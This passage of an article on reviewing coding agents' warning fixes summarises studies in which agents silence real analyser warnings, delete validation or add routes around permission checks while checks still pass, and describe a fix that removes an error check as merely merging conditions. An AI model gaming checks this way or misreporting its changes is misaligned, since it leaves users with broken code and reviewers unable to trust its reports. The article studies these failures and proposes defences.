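-cursor.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}")
+cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The new query always fails because it uses a question mark in place of a table name. Question marks are the standard way to pass values safely into a query, but SQLite, the database in the example, doesn't accept them for table names. The function catches database errors, so it would print a message instead of returning a count. Blyth and colleagues present this warning as resolved. A test that counted the rows of a real table would have caught the mistake.

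This kind of failure may be common. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found that when a warning contradicts the task, models tend to follow the warning and break the program. Warnings helped most when the model could fix the problem locally. The researchers recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before showing them to a model.

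### Looking for silenced warnings and missing checks

A program can search the added lines of a diff for suppression comments, unchecked types and catch-all handlers. It would find none in the invoice fix. But if it also searched the removed lines for error checks, it would find `raise ValueError`, and a reviewer would know to ask why the fix removed that line.

Searching for suppressions matters because a suppression passes most other checks automatically. In *CodeCureAgent*, 968 of the 1,000 changes (96.8%) compiled, cleared the warning and passed the tests, but 303 of those were suppressions. One of the researchers inspected 291 changes, one for each analyser rule, and judged 251 (86.3%) correct. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the inspected sample gives rare rules as much weight as common ones.

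In 24 of the 40 failures in the inspected sample, the agent misjudged whether the warning was real, and in 19 of those it silenced a real problem. In eight others it found no acceptable fix, and in the remaining eight its fix passed every check but was wrong. A team using this agent could therefore catch many of its mistakes by reviewing only the suppressions, which are usually one line long. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

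Removed checks are harder to find, and Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, report that relying on an analyser may even make them more common. They gave models 24 short programs that contained security defences and asked for ten rounds of improvements, such as new features or faster code. A change that failed the checks after a round didn't go in. At the end, another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, counted security problems that analyser rules don't cover, such as missing defences. These are the results for GPT-5-Nano:

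| Checks after each round | Ended with more serious analyser warnings | Ended with more hidden problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Analyser | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and analyser | 0% | 12.5% |
| Tests, analyser, size limit and protected defences | 0% | 2.1% |

When the analyser was the only check, the number of serious warnings did not rise in any program, but more programs ended with hidden problems than when there were no checks. Someone who looked only at the warnings would have thought the programs were safe.

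It is less certain that the analyser caused the increase. The study ran 96 series of changes per model, and the percentages correspond to 12 series without checks and 20 with the analyser. A simple significance test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean report as a sign of safety and attempted larger rewrites. But the total number of changed lines was almost the same with the analyser (71,348) as without it (71,998), which counts against that explanation. The study does show that an analyser fails to prevent hidden problems, and the fall to 2.1% is less likely to be due to chance. All the counts of hidden problems depend on one model's judgement, although the researchers confirmed three examples by hand.

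In one of those examples, a user asked the model to "simplify the code" and it deleted `validate_user_input`. In another, it was asked for faster code and replaced specific error handling with an empty `except` block. In the third, it was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a route around the permission check. The analyser reported nothing in any of them.

Chen and colleagues prevent such changes by listing a program's defences before the model edits it. Their tool looks for three things:

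- functions with names that begin with words such as `validate`, `sanitize` or `auth`
- statements such as `raise ValueError` and `raise PermissionError`
- functions that stand between a user's input and a risky operation, such as a database query

If a change removes one of the more important defences, the tool rejects the change or prompts the model to try again. For less important ones, it only gives a warning. The proposed invoice fix removes a `raise ValueError`, so this tool should at least give a warning.

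The protection can also prevent useful changes. With the full set of checks, the model completed 77% of the requested improvements. Some old checks should also be removed, because they duplicate another check or guard against something that can no longer happen. Chen and colleagues say developers should be able to overrule the tool in such cases, but their version doesn't yet allow it.

### Limiting the size of the edit

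The invoice fix removes five lines and adds two. A fix that only joined the two conditions would remove three and add two, so both would fall within any reasonable limit on changed lines.

Size was also a poor predictor of safety in Chen and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o, where the correlation between the number of changed lines and a rise in vulnerabilities was between 0.07 and 0.16, depending on the type of request. Size better predicted whether a fix would pass the automatic checks in *CodeCureAgent*, where 99.4% of single-line fixes passed, compared with 75% of the 36 fixes that changed several files. But some good fixes have to be large. If a rule requires a field to be private, for example, the programmer must edit every file that uses the field directly.

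If a change exceeds a size limit, it is therefore better to split it or review it more carefully than to reject it.

### Using a measure that the agent didn't optimise

An agent clearing a linter's warnings may make the code worse in ways the linter doesn't measure. A *held-out measure*, one that played no part in producing the fix, can sometimes detect this. Kadam recommends such measures and found that analyser loops kept code correct mainly when they included a gate such as a test suite.

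For the invoice fix, cognitive complexity is a held-out measure if the agent saw only the warning about nesting:

| Version | Cognitive complexity |
|---|---|
| Original, with the date check | 8 |
| Conditions joined, date check kept | 6 |
| Agent's fix, date check removed | 4 |

The measure rates the worst change best, and a readability score might too. Such held-out measures help catch cluttered code but not missing behaviour.

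A better check here is to run the old and new functions on the same automatically generated invoices and list any differences. If an invoice had no date, the old function would raise an error and the new one would return a number. The comparison can't show which result is right, but it gives the reviewer a specific question to answer.

### Asking another model

Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues (2023), in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?*, tested a second model as a filter between the analyser and the reviewer. Their tool, CORE, works in four steps:

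1. GPT-3.5-Turbo reads a flagged Python file, the warning and the official advice on fixing it, and writes ten possible revisions.
2. The analyser CodeQL discards revisions that still trigger the warning.
3. GPT-4 reads the diff for each remaining revision and scores it from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept). Unnecessary changes lower the score.
4. The tool shows a developer the revisions that scored 2 or 3.

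To test the filter, the researchers had 15 Python developers judge every revision that passed CodeQL, including those that GPT-4 had rejected. The files covered 52 analyser checks.

| | Passed CodeQL | Also passed GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Files with at least one such revision, out of 520 | 453 | 427 |
| Revisions | 2,397 | 1,984 |
| Revisions that developers rejected | 1,321 | 980 |
| Files with a revision that developers accepted | 320 | 308 |

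For 87.1% of the files, at least one revision passed CodeQL, but only 59.2% had a revision that also passed GPT-4's filter and a developer's review. Developers also rejected 341 of the 413 revisions that GPT-4 filtered out, but they would have accepted the other 72. The filter saved a lot of reading and lost acceptable revisions for only 12 files.

Developers still rejected about half of the revisions that passed both checks. In the 59.2% figure, a file counts as a success if any of up to ten revisions was acceptable, but someone still had to find that revision. The process included no tests, and both models are now very old, so a current system should do considerably better.

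The study also provides little evidence about legibility. The scoring instructions allowed comments to be deleted, and the developers followed the same instructions. A revision could therefore remove the only explanation of a strange line and still count as a success.

A model with these instructions should give the invoice fix a low score, because clearing the warning didn't require removing the date check. The model needs to see the diff, since the finished function alone doesn't show that the check ever existed. Even when it sees the diff, the model can be misled by code that misleads people, so its approval shouldn't be the final check.

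### What maintainers reject

Whether the invoice fix is acceptable depends on what a missing date means to the shop. A maintainer who knows that every invoice must have a date will reject the fix, while someone who assumes that draft invoices have no date may approve it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice checked whether code that passes tests is also ready to merge. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. Researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found none they could merge without further work.

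Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or type problems, and two had other quality problems, such as being verbose or hard to read. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one. These are rough estimates from a tiny sample, and both projects have unusually high standards.

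In the second, larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents as they would in normal work, without telling them who had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and nearly all the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

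Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Some had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. So the tests had missed functional faults as well as hard-to-read code. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was much worse than the Claude models'.

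METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

The newest model in the study dates from 2025. According to Kadam, the best system had reached 97% on the same benchmark's tests by September 2026. Maintainers may accept more of the newer models' work, but the test score can't show how much more.

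Maintainers of real projects often don't say why they reject a change. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests from 2025, with 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. In 67.9% of cases, nobody had given a reason. These are some of the reasons people did give:

| Reason for rejection | Agents | People |
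|---|---|---|
| Another solution replaced it | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Nobody was working on it any longer | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Too large or complex to review | 1.5% | 0% |
| Introduced bugs or broke compatibility | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| More complex than necessary | 0.2% | 0% |
| No confidence in AI-written code | 0.2% | 0% |

Being hard to read was rarely the stated reason for rejecting a change. About eight of the 545 rejected agent changes were too large to review, and seven of those came from Claude Code. One contributor withdrew a large change, apologized and promised to split it up. None of the 109 human changes had this reason, but that means little because we would expect fewer than two at the same rate.

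The table probably understates the problem, since a maintainer who can't follow a change may close it without saying why. But the table is also a reason not to assume that maintainers reject agents' work mainly because it is hard to read. In METR's study, maintainers had to give a reason for each rejection, and they cited code quality much more often than difficulty reading the code.

### Asking the reviewer for more than approval

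When a colleague removes a check, a reviewer can ask why. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) argues that reviewers can't question a model in the same way. The piece draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals.

A team could instead ask the reviewer to predict what the new code will do before approving it. For the invoice fix, a tool might prompt the reviewer to say what the function returns for a single unpaid invoice with no due date. If the reviewer answers "it raises an error", running the function would immediately show that they missed the change. A prediction is harder to give carelessly than an approval, and people are often confident about code they have misunderstood.

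In related experiments, Fry and colleagues asked people what patched code would do, and Balepur and colleagues asked students what would happen if their code changed. The questions revealed misunderstandings in both experiments, but neither required a correct answer before a fix could be accepted. The results therefore don't show whether predictions would stop people from approving bad changes, or whether the benefit would justify the extra time. Questions used to check a fix would also have to cover the right cases, because asking only about invoices with dates would give the reviewer false confidence.

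It also helps to compare the agent's description with what it changed. "Merge nested conditions" is true of the invoice fix but leaves out the deleted check. A second model could read the diff without the description and list every change in behaviour. A program could then show the reviewer any change the description didn't mention. Wadhwa and colleagues' study used a similar filter, in which GPT-4 compared each diff with the advice on how to fix the warning. The study is evidence that a model can spot some unnecessary changes, but it didn't test whether checking descriptions helps reviewers.

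### Will people still need to read code?

Keeping code legible may still be worthwhile even if machines can write, test and maintain it. In its 2025 study, METR considers whether AI systems could need lower standards of documentation and code quality than people do, because they have memorised more, work faster and cost less. METR thinks this is possible but somewhat unlikely, because such standards seem generally useful as projects grow.

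A script that runs once and produces a result that is easy to check doesn't need to be well written. People can also usually ignore the machine code that a compiler produces, because they can read the source code and the compiler reliably preserves its meaning. With an agent, the equivalent of the source code is often a short request in English. "Count the overdue invoices" doesn't specify how to handle a missing date, so the agent decides, and the only record of its decision is in the code.

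Tests can record such decisions, but only the ones somebody thought of. Kadam found that the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark based on real projects. Better tests would catch more of these problems, but someone would still have to check that the tests describe what the users want, especially if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests.

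A mathematical proof goes further than tests because it covers every possible input. But it only proves that the code meets a written specification. Suppose the specification for the invoice function is:

> The result is the number of unpaid invoices with a due date before today.

The agent's fix meets this specification. But if the shop wants an error when a date is missing, the specification is wrong, and no proof will reveal that. If the specification said "on or before today", a function that counted invoices due today as overdue would be proved correct. A person therefore has to understand the specification, even if they never read the code. Checking the specification instead of the code could save a lot of work when the specification is much shorter. For a function this small, the two are about the same length, and the code may be easier to check.

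People could also stop reading code if models maintained unclear code as well as clear code. Some indirect evidence suggests, however, that models benefit from the same things as people. Lunghi and colleagues found that two older models often failed when a fix required restructuring the code, which is a reason to keep code organised so that changes stay local. Models in Wynter's experiment often missed breaches of a project's architectural rules, so writing these rules down clearly might help both models and people.

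*SlopCodeBench* shows that agents' programs grow more tangled as the agents extend them, but it doesn't show whether tangled code makes the next change harder for the agent. None of these studies compared how a model makes the same change to clear and unclear versions of the same program, so they can't separate the effect of clarity from the difficulty of the task.

Some automatic checks also depend on readable code. Chen and colleagues' tool recognises `validate_user_input` as a defence partly by its name. If an agent renamed it `step2`, the tool would have to find it by tracing how data moves through the program, and a defence that didn't fit the expected pattern could disappear without warning.
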